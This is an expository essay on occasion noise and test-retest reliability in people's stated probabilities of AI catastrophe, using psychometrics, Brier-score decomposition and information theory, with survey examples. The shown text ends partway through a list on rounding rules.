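# Occasion noise in AI catastrophe estimates: how test-retest reliability limits what a stated probability can tell us

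## What counts as noise in a probability estimate?

Occasion noise is variation in one person's answers to the same question on different occasions, when the relevant information has not changed. Suppose we ask an expert the same question on three Mondays in a row: what is the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a disaster about as severe and lasting, before 2100? The expert answers 5% in the first week, 15% in the second and 8% in the third. Between Mondays the expert reads nothing about AI, discusses it with nobody and thinks of no new argument, so the differences between the answers are occasion noise.

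Each of the three answers is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person expects an event given what they know. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to compute a frequency, so the number has to come from a person's judgment, and it makes sense to ask how good a measuring instrument that judgment is. Wallsten and Budescu (1983), in *Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, argued that the usual ways of eliciting probabilities are instances of the general methods psychologists use to scale psychological variables. If so, the theory behind psychological tests applies to probabilities too.

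Most of the vocabulary comes from that theory. A person's settled judgment is the average answer that person would give over many occasions with the same information. Test theorists call it the true score, a misleading name because a settled judgment can be badly wrong. The expert's three answers average 9.3%, which is a rough estimate of the expert's settled judgment. Reliability is the share of the variance in many people's answers that comes from differences between their settled judgments rather than from occasion noise. Validity is how strongly answers track what they are meant to track, usually expressed as a correlation. Low reliability limits how high validity can be, but high reliability doesn't guarantee high validity, because people can be consistently wrong.

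### The log-odds scale

A change from 5% to 15% triples the stated risk, while a change from 45% to 55% raises it by less than a quarter, even though both are changes of ten percentage points. Log-odds capture this difference. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1−p).

| Answer | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 15% | 3 to 17 | −1.73 |
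| 8% | 2 to 23 | −2.44 |

On the log-odds scale, 5% and 15% are 1.21 apart, while 45% and 55% are 0.40 apart. Moving from 1% to 2% is a change of 0.70, while moving from 50% to 51% is a change of 0.04.

These distances are preferable because they correspond to amounts of evidence. By Bayes' theorem, a new observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a ratio: the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of that ratio the weight of evidence. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so initial log-odds plus weight of evidence give final log-odds, as Good wrote in *Weight of Evidence*. Good also showed that plain subtraction treats unequal shifts in probability as equal. Adding 1/4 takes a probability from 1/2 to 3/4, from 3/4 to certainty, or from 0.9 to an impossible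 1.15.

To justify moving from 5% to 15%, the expert would need evidence about 3.4 times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Moving from 45% to 55% would require a ratio of only about 1.5. Turing measured weight of evidence in decibans. One deciban is a ratio of roughly 5 to 4, which Good took to be about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. The expert's estimate shifted by a little over five decibans between the first and second Monday without any new evidence.

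People seem to treat probabilities in a somewhat similar way. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of number sense and probability judgment, cites findings that the step from 0.99 to 1 feels larger than the step from 0.50 to 0.51. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reviews research showing that people's repeated probabilities for the same event vary more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. A constant amount of noise in log-odds would produce that pattern. The expert's noise SD, the standard deviation of the answers around the settled judgment, is about 5.1 percentage points or 0.61 log-odds, though three answers give only a crude estimate. If the settled judgment is 50%, noise of 0.61 log-odds spreads typical answers from 35% to 65%. If it is 1%, the same noise spreads them from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The second range is only about 1.3 percentage points wide,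 but its top is more than three times its bottom.

Answers of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to decide how to handle a respondent who types 0 where another would type 0.1. The average also depends on the scale. The expert's three answers average 9.3% in percentage points, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 8.5%. Anyone who multiplies a probability by a number of deaths still cares about differences in percentage points.

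### The parts of error

Occasion noise is one part of a larger account of error in *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their measure of overall error is the mean squared error: take each judgment's distance from the correct answer, square it, and average. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the two basic equations. Mean squared error equals bias² plus noise², and noise² in turn equals level noise² plus pattern noise². Pattern noise then splits into two independent sources, stable pattern noise and occasion noise, as a review of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books explains. Substituting gives the full division:

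mean squared error = bias² + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Bias is the average error of the whole group. Level noise comes from some people giving higher answers than others on average. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how particular people respond to particular questions. Bias and noise contribute equally to mean squared error, which is the sum of their squares. Slides from the National Academies illustrate this with two sets of estimates, one with a bias of 3.16 and no noise, the other with noise of 3.16 and no bias. The mean squared error is about 10 in both.

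To illustrate the arithmetic, the table lists two invented experts' settled judgments in log-odds, with percentages in brackets. Expert A is the one from the three-Mondays example.

| | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Equally severe engineered pandemic by 2100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | −2.4 (8.3%) | −3.4 (3.2%) | −2.9 |
| Expert B | −4.4 (1.2%) | −4.0 (1.8%) | −4.2 |

The average of all four entries is −3.55. Expert A's average is 0.65 above it and Expert B's is 0.65 below, because A is gloomier about the future in general. This 0.65 deviation is level noise, and its square is 0.42. General gloom doesn't fully explain A's worry about AI, though. Given A's overall level and the pair's slightly higher rating of AI risk than pandemic risk, one would predict −2.75 for A on AI, but the actual entry is −2.4. The remaining 0.35 is stable pattern noise. Perhaps A finds arguments about uncontrollable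 machines persuasive, while B thinks them far-fetched and worries more about laboratories. Each of the four entries has a remainder of that size, and its square is 0.12.

The variation in Expert A's estimates, from 5% to 15% to 8%, is occasion noise. If B's estimates vary as much, the square of the occasion noise is 0.37. For bias, suppose that someone who weighed all of today's evidence perfectly would put both risks 0.5 log-odds below the pair's averages, perhaps because people who fear catastrophe are more likely to become experts in it. The square of that bias adds 0.25. The total is 1.16, and occasion noise makes up a little under a third of it.

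Reliability depends on who is answering. On the same figures, if half the experts in a field were like A and half like B, their settled judgments about AI would have a variance of 1.0, and reliability would be 1.0/(1.0 + 0.37), or 0.73. If the B half moved up to −3.0 (4.7%), the experts would agree more, so the variance of settled judgments would fall to 0.09 and reliability to about 0.2, even though each expert's answers were as steady as before.

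Real forecasts contain both kinds of lasting disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that brought together risk specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, which resembles level noise. The gap was especially large for long-run threats from AI, which resembles stable pattern noise. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

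Whether such disagreement counts as noise is debatable. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman defined noise as unwanted variability and had in mind organizations that should speak with one voice, such as courts or insurers. AI forecasters don't belong to such an organization, and a specialist and a superforecaster may have good reasons to differ. Occasion noise is harder to justify, as when an expert says 5% one week and 15% the next with no reason for the change. But in the same interview, Kahneman called noise within one person "very confusing" and said that the book was mainly about variability across people.

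### What occasion noise is not

An answer that changes because of new evidence is not noisy, however far it moves. If Expert A had gone from 5% to 15% after reading a report of an AI system escaping its developers' control, the change might have been too large or too small, but it would not have been noise. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the distinction with coins. In each of many rounds, someone flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who learns the result of the first flip answers 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Those answers have a variance of 0.0625, all of which is information because the answers are correlated with the outcome. Another forecaster hears about an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first flip. This forecaster also answers 0% or 50%, with the same variance, but all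 of it is noise because the unrelated coin has no bearing on the outcome.

Whether a change in an estimate was an update depends on what prompted it, so we can't tell from its size. Definitions of noise also differ. Satopää and colleagues count any variability unrelated to the outcome as noise, which includes the misled forecaster's mistake. But if that forecaster heard about the same irrelevant coin twice and made the same mistake each time, they would give the same answer, and asking again would reveal no occasion noise.

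With AI, it can be hard to tell noise from a justified change in an estimate. Three uneventful weeks are weak evidence against a catastrophe in the next twelve months, so a slightly lower estimate is correct, but they should barely affect an estimate for the rest of the century.

Occasion noise is the variation that remains in a person's estimates when the wording of the question stays fixed, including the time limit and the definition of catastrophe. "Human extinction by 2100" and "extinction or permanent loss of control, at any time" describe different events, so a person who gives 3% for one and 12% for the other may be perfectly consistent. Even when two wordings describe the same event, one may reliably draw higher answers, as some wordings do in surveys about AI. Because that effect recurs whenever the wording is used, it isn't occasion noise.

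Noise is also different from the uncertainty within a single answer, though people confuse the two. Somebody who answers 50% every Monday for a year has no occasion noise, even though 50% expresses as much uncertainty about an event as a probability can. Somebody who answers 0.5%, 3% and 1% on three occasions is noisy, despite thinking catastrophe unlikely every time. A range doesn't measure noise either. If Expert A had written "somewhere between 3% and 20%", that would have described how firm A thought the number was, and the range itself could come out differently the next week.

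A deeper worry is that Expert A may have no exact probability for the answers to vary around. Good held that probabilities with upper and lower limits are more fundamental than sharp ones. On that view, A has to pick a point from a range when a form demands one number, and A made three such picks on the three Mondays. This may well be what happens. The definition of a settled judgment still works, because it refers only to the average of the answers A would give, not to a number stored in A's mind. It is still a mistake to read a single pick as A's considered view.

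### Measuring noise without an outcome

Noise can be detected without knowing the correct answer, which is needed to detect bias. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain this with a shooting range in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book. The front of a target shows how far the shots landed from the bull's-eye. The bull's-eye isn't visible from the back, so nobody looking from there can tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place, but they can see the scatter of the shots just as well.

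Each answer is the sum of the correct value, the person's lasting error, and that day's noise. Subtracting the second answer from the first cancels the correct value and the lasting error, leaving only the difference between the two days' noise. If the noise on the two days is independent and equally large, the variance of that difference is twice the noise variance. A researcher who asks many people twice can therefore calculate the noise SD without knowing the correct value, by dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2.

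Nothing else is available for AI catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain where feedback on accuracy is slow and long-range scenarios are hard to score objectively. If extinction occurred, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, that outcome will provide little evidence about which of Expert A's answers was better, since the first made it 95% likely and the second 85%. The ratio is 1.12, or about half a deciban, which is less than Good thought a person could notice. A single outcome would not separate bias from noise either. Satopää and colleagues call that separation difficult, "arguably impossible", for forecasts of one event, and their own method relies on many events.

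A consistent estimate is not necessarily accurate. If Expert A had written 8% on all three Mondays, the correct figure could still have been 0.1% or 60%. A published estimate that its author gave only once contains an unknown amount of occasion noise. In a passage quoted in *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023), Kahneman and his co-authors compare such a judgment to one shot from an unsteady hand: it could have landed elsewhere, but one hole in the target cannot show how far away.

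Asking people the same question again can reveal this noise, but those who recognize the question tend to repeat their earlier answer, to save effort and to stay consistent, according to another passage in Hai-Jew. Answers repeated from memory make the noise look smaller than it is. The question therefore has to be repeated after people have forgotten their number but before they learn anything that ought to change it.

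## How does noise limit what an estimate can tell us?

Suppose a researcher asks a hundred experts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, waits until they have forgotten their numbers, asks again, and finds that the two sets of answers correlate at 0.6. This inconsistency limits how much we can learn from either set. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that random measurement errors weaken the observed correlation between two quantities, an effect he called attenuation.

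### The ceiling

A textbook chapter by William Revelle, *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, gives the derivation in modern notation. Write each answer as

x = t + e

where t is the person's settled judgment and e is that day's noise. Spearman thought of such errors as accidents that "occur quite impartially in every direction", so they average zero and have no correlation with t. The variance of the answers is then the variance of t plus the variance of e, and reliability is the variance of t divided by the variance of x.

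Now let y be whatever the answers are supposed to track. If the noise has nothing to do with y, it adds nothing to the covariance between answers and y, so cov(x, y) = cov(t, y). But a correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and the noise does enlarge the standard deviation of the answers. So

corr(x, y) = corr(t, y) × SD(t)/SD(x) = corr(t, y) × √reliability

The validity of the answers is the validity of the settled judgments multiplied by the square root of reliability. No correlation can exceed 1, so even if the settled judgments correlated perfectly with y, the validity of the answers could not exceed √reliability. This ceiling is 0.71 for a reliability of 0.5, 0.77 for 0.6 and 0.95 for 0.9.

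An estimate's correlation with another measure can be as high as the square root of the estimate's reliability. Lane's *Measurement*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.81, which could correlate as high as 0.90 with another measure. The chapter also mentions the intuition, which people often have, that the limit is the reliability itself because an answer can hardly agree with something else better than with a repeat of itself. But a retest compares two noisy answers, so noise lowers the correlation twice, whereas it lowers the correlation only once when one noisy answer is compared with a noise-free target. For our hundred experts, each noisy answer multiplies the correlation by √0.6, so the ceiling is 0.77 with one noisy answer and the retest correlation is 0.6 with two.

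Lane adds that a real test is very unlikely to reach its ceiling, because the other measure would have to be a perfectly reliable test of the same thing. The multiplication is therefore usually more informative than the ceiling. If the experts' settled judgments correlate at 0.5 with the target, a reliability of 0.6 lowers the correlation for their stated answers to 0.39. Raising reliability to 0.9 would increase it to 0.47, and removing the noise completely would increase it only to 0.5.

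Researchers also use the formula in reverse to estimate what a correlation would have been without noise, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, did this for two laboratory tests of impulse control that about a hundred students took twice, roughly three weeks apart. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 0.90. They offered the corrected figure as an illustration and warned against drawing inferences from it, because the observed correlation and both reliabilities are themselves estimates. According to Revelle's chapter, Schmidt and Hunter want every measure corrected, while Borsboom and Mellenbergh would rather build the errors into a statistical model from the start. A corrected correlation describes people's settled judgments, but a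 survey reader has only their answers, which include the noise.

Surveying more experts doesn't correct a correlation weakened by noise. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, Yule's textbook, notes that increasing the number of observations alone does not remove the gap between observed and true correlations. Asking ten thousand experts once each would measure the weakened correlation very precisely, but it would be just as weak. Averaging several answers from each expert would strengthen the correlation by reducing the noise.

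### The cost in accuracy

The correlation shows whether higher answers go with higher values of the target, but not how far the answers are from the truth. For probabilities, the usual measure of that distance is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over forecasts. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better (Hebling Vieira, 2026, *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*). Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

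Put t + e in place of the stated probability and expand the square:

E[(t + e − y)²] = E[(t − y)²] + 2E[e(t − y)] + E[e²]

The middle term is zero if the noise averages zero and is independent of both the settled judgment and the outcome. This leaves the score the settled judgments would have earned, plus the variance of the noise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) treats this as a special case of a more general result. For many scoring rules, a decomposition specific to the rule separates a forecast's variation around its average from the distance between that average and the best possible forecast. For the Brier score, these two parts are the usual variance and squared bias.

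A coin game from Satopää and colleagues allows an exact check of both formulas. Forecasters predict whether two flips will both land heads. One who learns the first flip gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Another learns the first flip and the flip of an unrelated coin, mistakes them for the two flips being predicted, and says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Satopää and colleagues calculate that this forecaster has the same information as the first, 0.0625, plus noise with a variance of 0.125. The second forecaster is completely wrong in two of the eight equally likely cases, for an average Brier score of 0.25, which is worse than the first forecaster's by 0.125, exactly the noise variance.

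The ceiling formula works here too. The first forecaster's answers correlate with the outcome at 0.58. The second forecaster's reliability is 0.0625/0.1875, or one third, and its square root is also 0.58. The formula predicts that the second forecaster's answers correlate with the outcome at 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.33, and counting the eight cases gives the same figure.

Hebling Vieira's contribution is to rearrange the Brier score into three parts that can't go below zero:

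- the squared gap between the standard deviation of the forecasts and that of the outcomes
- a penalty for imperfect correlation with the outcomes
- the squared gap between the average forecast and the average outcome

In the coin game, noise moves the first of these in the forecaster's favour. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.43. The better forecaster's answers have a standard deviation of only 0.25, which adds a penalty of 0.03, while the noisy forecaster's answers have the same standard deviation as the outcomes and so add no penalty. But noise also raises the correlation penalty from 0.09 to 0.25, which more than cancels that gain. Noisy forecasts can therefore look suitably bold, with about the right number of very high and very low answers, even though those answers are given in the wrong cases. The third part is zero for both forecasters, whose answers average 25%.

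Noise worsens the Brier score very little for rare events. Expert A's noise, with an SD of about 5.1 percentage points, adds 0.0026 to the score. For comparison, someone who says 10% for every event in a set where 10% of the events happen scores 0.09. The same noise has an SD of 0.61 in log-odds, and noise of that size affects the score very differently at different probabilities. Around a settled judgment of 50%, it comes to roughly 14 percentage points and adds 0.02. Around 1%, it comes to less than one point and adds under 0.0001, even though typical answers there still range more than threefold. That range barely affects the Brier score, which squares differences in percentage points, but it might matter to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

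### The limit in bits

Information theory offers a third way to express the limit. One bit is the amount we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The mutual information between two quantities is how much, on average, knowing one of them reduces our uncertainty about the other. Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *On a General Theoretical Framework of Reliability*, discuss a standard way of turning this into a number between 0 and 1: if M is the mutual information in natural-logarithm units, take 1 − exp(−2M). When both quantities are normally distributed, the result equals their squared correlation. The squared correlation between answers and settled judgments is the reliability, so we can solve for M and convert to bits:

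information = −½ log₂(1 − reliability)

This is the exact amount of information an answer gives about the settled judgment behind it if both the noise and the settled judgments are normally distributed. If only the noise is normal, this is the maximum.

| Reliability | Ceiling | Bits about the settled judgment | Chance that answer and settled judgment fall on the same side of the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
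| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.66 | 90% |

The last column is in bits and assumes that both are normal. Learning for certain whether an expert's settled judgment is above or below the group average takes one bit. At a reliability of 0.6, one answer provides less than that, and a reader who sorts the experts into worried and unworried halves by one answer each will misplace about one in five of them.

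Bits have a practical advantage over correlations. Liu and colleagues point out that mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation of the scores, while a correlation changes under nonlinear ones. An answer carries the same information whether we write it as a percentage or in log-odds. The formula still needs a scale on which the noise is roughly normal, and log-odds are a better candidate than percentages.

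So far this is information about what the expert thinks. Information about the catastrophe itself can only be less, or at most equal, because under our assumptions the answer has no connection to the event except through the settled judgment. There is also a separate limit, since nobody can supply more information about an event than there is uncertainty about it. That uncertainty is the event's entropy:

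H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no event is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance, learning for certain whether it will happen would give us 0.47 bits on average. An answer with a reliability of 0.6 can carry up to 0.66 bits about the settled judgment. Because that is more than 0.47 bits, the noise bound doesn't limit what the answer could tell us about the catastrophe. At 10%, the bound limits this only when reliability drops below about 0.48.

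Noise can still do harm when the event is rare, because a bound that rules nothing out allows for a large loss of information. In the coin game, the entropy of whether both flips land heads is 0.81 bits. The first flip supplies 0.31 bits, but a forecaster who mixes in an unrelated coin is left with 0.07. The information bound is therefore the least useful of the three limits for an unlikely event, though it does describe how well we can infer an expert's view from one number.

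### What validity means for a single event

An AI catastrophe by 2100 is one event, so the outcome is the same for everyone who forecasts it. Because the outcome has no variance, its correlation with their answers is undefined. We need something that varies to assess validity, and the three candidates are people, questions and dates.

People's estimates can correlate with other differences between them, such as their record on questions that have already resolved or whether they support a pause in AI development. If reliability is 0.6, no such correlation should exceed 0.77. This limits what we can learn about a person from their estimate, which matters to anyone who sorts experts into groups by their estimates and then looks for what else divides the groups. The limit has no direct bearing on how dangerous AI is.

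Across questions, answers can correlate with outcomes. Reliability is then the share of the variance across questions that comes from settled judgments, and it limits how well answers can separate likely events from unlikely ones. Chance sets another limit that is often much lower. Suppose the real probabilities of a set of events average 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Even if a forecaster stated every probability correctly, the answers would correlate with the outcomes at just 0.13, because most of the variation in outcomes is luck. With a reliability of 0.6, the correlation would drop to 0.10. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (Stewart and Lusk, 1994) lists the predictability of the environment separately from two kinds of reliability, one for how forecasters take in information and one for how they process it. A weak correlation with outcomes is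 therefore poor evidence of noise. Applying any of this to AI catastrophe also requires assuming that people are about as noisy and as well informed there as on questions that do resolve. I don't see how anyone could check whether they are as well informed.

A person's answers on different dates can reflect changes in the evidence. Reliability is likely to be lower for these comparisons than for comparisons between people, because one person's settled judgment probably moves less over a few years than settled judgments differ between people. If Expert A's settled judgment moves with a standard deviation of 0.3 log-odds and the noise SD is 0.61, reliability over time is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.37), or about 0.2, and the ceiling is 0.44. A's answers could therefore be reliable enough to show that A is more worried than most colleagues but still be a poor guide to whether A is becoming more worried.

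We cannot tell from the ceiling in any of these cases whether an estimate of 8% is too high, because adding a constant to every answer leaves every correlation unchanged. *Assessing test-retest reliability of psychological measures* (Aldridge, Dovey and Wade, 2017) illustrates this with two teachers who marked the same 14 exams and differed by about 1.5 points on average. Shifting one set of marks until the average difference was about 46 points did not change the correlation. Similarly, all hundred experts could overstate the odds of catastrophe sevenfold without changing their retest correlation. We could use Hebling Vieira's third term to detect the error, but only if we had outcomes to compare the estimates with.

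For a single number, the noise SD, which test theorists call the standard error of measurement, is more useful than the reliability coefficient. The course notes *Reliability and Classical Test Theory* explain that a reliability coefficient describes a set of scores, within which individual scores can differ in precision. Lane calculates the noise SD as the standard deviation of all the answers times √(1 − reliability). If the hundred experts' answers have a standard deviation of 1 log-odds unit and a reliability of 0.6, the noise SD is 0.63 log-odds units.

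We can also use reliability to interpret an extreme answer. By a formula in Revelle's chapter, the best linear guess at someone's settled judgment starts from the group average and moves towards their answer by a fraction of the gap equal to the reliability. Say the experts' average is −3 in log-odds, or 4.7%, and one of them answers 30%. With a reliability of 0.6, the best guess at that expert's settled judgment is about 15%. Very high answers tend to come from people who are more worried than average and who also happened to answer high that day, and the reverse is true of very low answers. This adjustment assumes we know nothing else about the expert. Somebody who has defended 30% in print for years has in effect answered many times, so their answer needs less adjustment. The adjustment also estimates only what the expert thinks, and the expert may be wrong.

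### Where the assumptions fail

The ceiling depends on the noise being unrelated to the target, and an ordinary survey can violate that assumption. Suppose a survey asks for a catastrophe estimate and, on the next page, for support for a pause. A respondent in a gloomy mood gives a higher number and also more support. If settled judgments correlate with support at 0.5, reliability is 0.6, and the day's noise correlates with support at 0.3, the two answers correlate at 0.58. That is higher than both the 0.39 predicted by the standard formula and the 0.5 correlation for settled judgments, because the answers share a temporary mood.

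An observed correlation above the limit is a warning sign. Lane cites Vul and colleagues, who found that many studies reported correlations between brain activity and personality higher than the reliabilities of the measures would allow. A closer look found serious flaws in those studies' data analysis.

Apparent noise can also be related to the event, usually because it isn't really noise. Suppose an expert hears a rumour about a near-accident at an AI company, forgets where the worry came from, and answers 15% instead of 8%. A researcher who doesn't know about the rumour counts the difference as occasion noise. If such rumours are more common in worlds that are heading for catastrophe, this apparent noise carries information about the outcome. The middle term in the Brier expansion is then negative, and the noise raises the expected Brier score by less than its variance.

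Errors that resemble each other on the two occasions cause the opposite problem. If real reliability is 0.6 but some experts remember their first answer and repeat it, the retest correlation might be 0.8. We would then calculate a ceiling of 0.89 when the real one is 0.77.

Noise can also bias the average estimate, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Revelle's chapter borrows an example from Lord and Novick about sorting chicks by sex. A sorter can only misjudge a male chick as female, so the errors don't average out to the truth. Similarly, someone who thinks the risk is practically zero will make nearly all their errors upward. If their answers vary around 1% with noise of 0.61 log-odds, the average of the stated probabilities is about 1.2%.

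The ceiling mostly holds despite this, because we defined the settled judgment as the average answer. That average already includes the upward lean, so the remaining errors average zero around it. Liu and colleagues describe the true score the same way, as an expected value whose errors can't correlate with it. But the average is no longer quite the number the person would defend if pressed. The size of the noise in percentage points also depends on the level of the estimate, so the formula for bits is only approximate on that scale. Switching to log-odds reduces these problems, except for respondents who type 0.

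### Agreement lowers reliability

As with Experts A and B, reliability can fall without anybody becoming noisier. Hedge and colleagues wrote about this. Psychologists had used laboratory tasks to measure how people differ, but the tasks did this badly because they produce the same effect in nearly everyone.

Two tasks from one of their experiments, with about 40 students, had similar noise but very different reliability. In the first, an arrow tells people where to look, and the score is how much a misleading arrow slows them down. In the second, people name a large letter made up of small letters, and the score is how much mismatched small letters slow them down. The noise in an individual's score was 13 milliseconds for the arrows and 14 for the letters, but the reliabilities were 0.70 and 0. (One unusual participant raised the arrow task's reliability, which was 0.56 without that person.)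 The reliabilities differed because the students varied in how much the arrows affected them, but hardly at all in how much the letters did.

The same thing happens with probabilities. The table shows four imaginary groups of experts. In each group, the experts' settled judgments centre on 5% on the log-odds scale, and every expert has a noise SD of 0.61 log-odds.

| SD of settled judgments (log-odds) | Middle two thirds of settled judgments | Reliability | Ceiling |
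|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 0.9% to 24% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 2.4% to 10% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.61 | 2.8% to 8.8% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 4.1% to 6.0% | 0.10 | 0.31 |

A researcher who saw only the retest correlations would probably conclude that the first group was more careful than the last, although experts in both are equally likely to say 3% one week and 9% the next. Aldridge and colleagues make the same point with children's heights. A sample aged 3 to 10 will show a higher retest correlation than a sample aged 3 to 5, even if the measurement errors are identical in both. They also report food ratings that correlated at 0.93 across two occasions, while individual ratings differed by between 15.7 and 226.7 points. Lane concludes that reliability is a property of a test in a given population. A retest correlation from a survey of AI researchers, who disagree widely, wouldn't apply to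 the staff of one safety organisation. Anyone who publishes such a correlation should also publish the noise SD.

The high-reliability group is not necessarily the better one to consult. In the last group, one answer is almost useless for telling the experts apart, but their views differ little, and if their shared view of about 5% is right, every answer is a noisy estimate of the right number. In the first group, one answer is a fairly good guide to an expert's view. But if the experts are all estimating the same risk from the same evidence, 0.9% and 24% can't both be right, and most of the spread that gives the group its reliability of 0.90 is error.

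## How much do people's probabilities change when they are asked again?

The same occasion noise can look large or small depending on how a researcher reports it. Suppose a group of students give probabilities for the same questions in two sessions. The retest correlation is 0.7, and the average absolute change in their answers is 8 percentage points.

The difference between two answers has a standard deviation √2 times the noise SD. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average size of that difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 of its standard deviation. The average change is therefore about 1.13 times the noise SD (0.80 × √2). Dividing the students' 8 points by 1.13 gives a noise SD of about 7 percentage points.

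Occasion noise raises the students' Brier score by its variance, which is about 0.07², or 0.005. If their mean score is 0.22, noise accounts for only about 2% of it. Steadier answers would not reduce the rest, which comes from problems such as not knowing which answer is right.

A retest correlation of 0.7 sounds much worse than that because it means noise makes up 30% of the variance in the answers. But that variance is small. If the noise has an SD of 7 points, the answers have an SD of about 13 points, which is a variance of 0.016. The Brier score is much larger because it squares the whole distance between an uncertain forecast, such as 60%, and an outcome of 0 or 1.

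The effect of noise also looks larger when compared with the students' improvement over constant answers of 50%. Those answers would score 0.25, and the students beat that by only 0.03. Without noise they would beat it by 0.035, so noise removes about a seventh of the improvement their settled judgments could achieve.

### The half scale

Suppose also that the students' answers run from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Researchers can use this half scale when people first pick the likelier of two answers and then say how sure they are. It leaves less room for settled judgments to differ, which lowers the retest correlation. If a full scale doubled the variance of the answers and left the noise unchanged, the noise's share of the variance would drop from 30% to 15% and the correlation would rise from 0.7 to 0.85. But it is a guess that the noise would stay the same.

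A half scale can also hide changes. Suppose somebody is 60% sure of one answer in the first session and 60% sure of the other answer in the second. The researcher records 60% both times, although the person's probability for the first answer has fallen from 60% to 40%. The researcher will miss this reversal unless they also record which answer the person picked. Reversals should be most common near 50%, where people have the least basis for choosing an answer.

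### Whole sittings that run high or low

A single correlation can't show how people's answers changed. Curley and Golden (1996), in *Improved test-retest reliability criteria as applied to probability assessments*, argued that researchers looking for systematic changes should test directly for shifts in the average and in the spread rather than rely on regression coefficients. In their data, shifts in the average were about 2.5 times as likely as shifts in the spread. The averages moved in no consistent direction, but the spread tended to shrink over the early sessions.

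If a person's answers all run high on one day and low on another, the errors within a sitting are not independent. Asking for twenty probabilities in one sitting will then average out small errors on particular questions, but not whatever shifted all the answers that day. The shrinking spread is a separate concern, because people may still be getting used to the scale the first time they use it, which is when most surveys collect their answers.

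The format of the answer also affects measurement error. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* compared a 0-to-100 probability scale with two seven-point rating scales in two studies. Answers on the three scales were highly correlated, but the probability scale had more random error and more method-specific error than either rating scale. Offering 101 options evidently doesn't make people's judgments finer. But a seven-point scale can hide large differences in estimates of AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and someone who thinks it is 2% might both tick "very unlikely", and their answers would look reliable because the scale is too coarse to separate them.

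### The chance of living to 75

De Bresser (2016), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations*, studied people's estimates of how likely they are to reach a certain age, a question they have good reason to think about. Members of a Dutch household panel answered it in two surveys, mostly in June of 2011 and 2012. The Pension Barometer accepted any whole number from 0 to 100, while the DNB Household Survey used whole numbers from 0 ("no chance at all") to 10 ("absolutely certain"). In 2,187 matched records, each covering one person in one year, the average gap between the surveys was 3.3 weeks and the median was one week.

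| Living to | Correlation between surveys (men, women) | Identical answers | Compatible with least rounding | Compatible with most rounding | Implied noise SD in percentage points (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.66, 0.56 | 22% | 37% | 77% | 12, 14 |
| 80 | 0.68, 0.56 | 22% | 31% | 75% | 13, 15 |
| 85 | 0.58, 0.61 | 18% | 26% | 68% | 16, 15 |
| 90 | 0.55, 0.53 | 16% | 24% | 61% | 17, 17 |

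The last column estimates the noise by applying Lane's formula, standard deviation × √(1 − reliability), to de Bresser's figures, treating the correlation between the surveys as the reliability. Near the average answers, this noise is 0.5 to 0.75 log-odds.

Few of these people can have learned anything in the weeks between surveys that should change their life expectancy. De Bresser checked this by looking only at people who rated their health the same in both surveys, and then only at people who took the surveys within four weeks of each other. The share of compatible answers was the same in both checks, so he concluded that the differences were probably measurement error rather than real changes in expectation.

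### Rounding

Much of the disagreement might be harmless if people round. A respondent who thinks 72% could type 70 in one survey and 7 in the other, or 75 in one and 7 in the other, without having changed their mind at all. De Bresser therefore treated each answer as an interval and asked whether the two intervals overlapped. He tried three rules:

- Everyone rounds as little as the survey allows, to the nearest 1 on the long scale and the nearest 10 on the short one.
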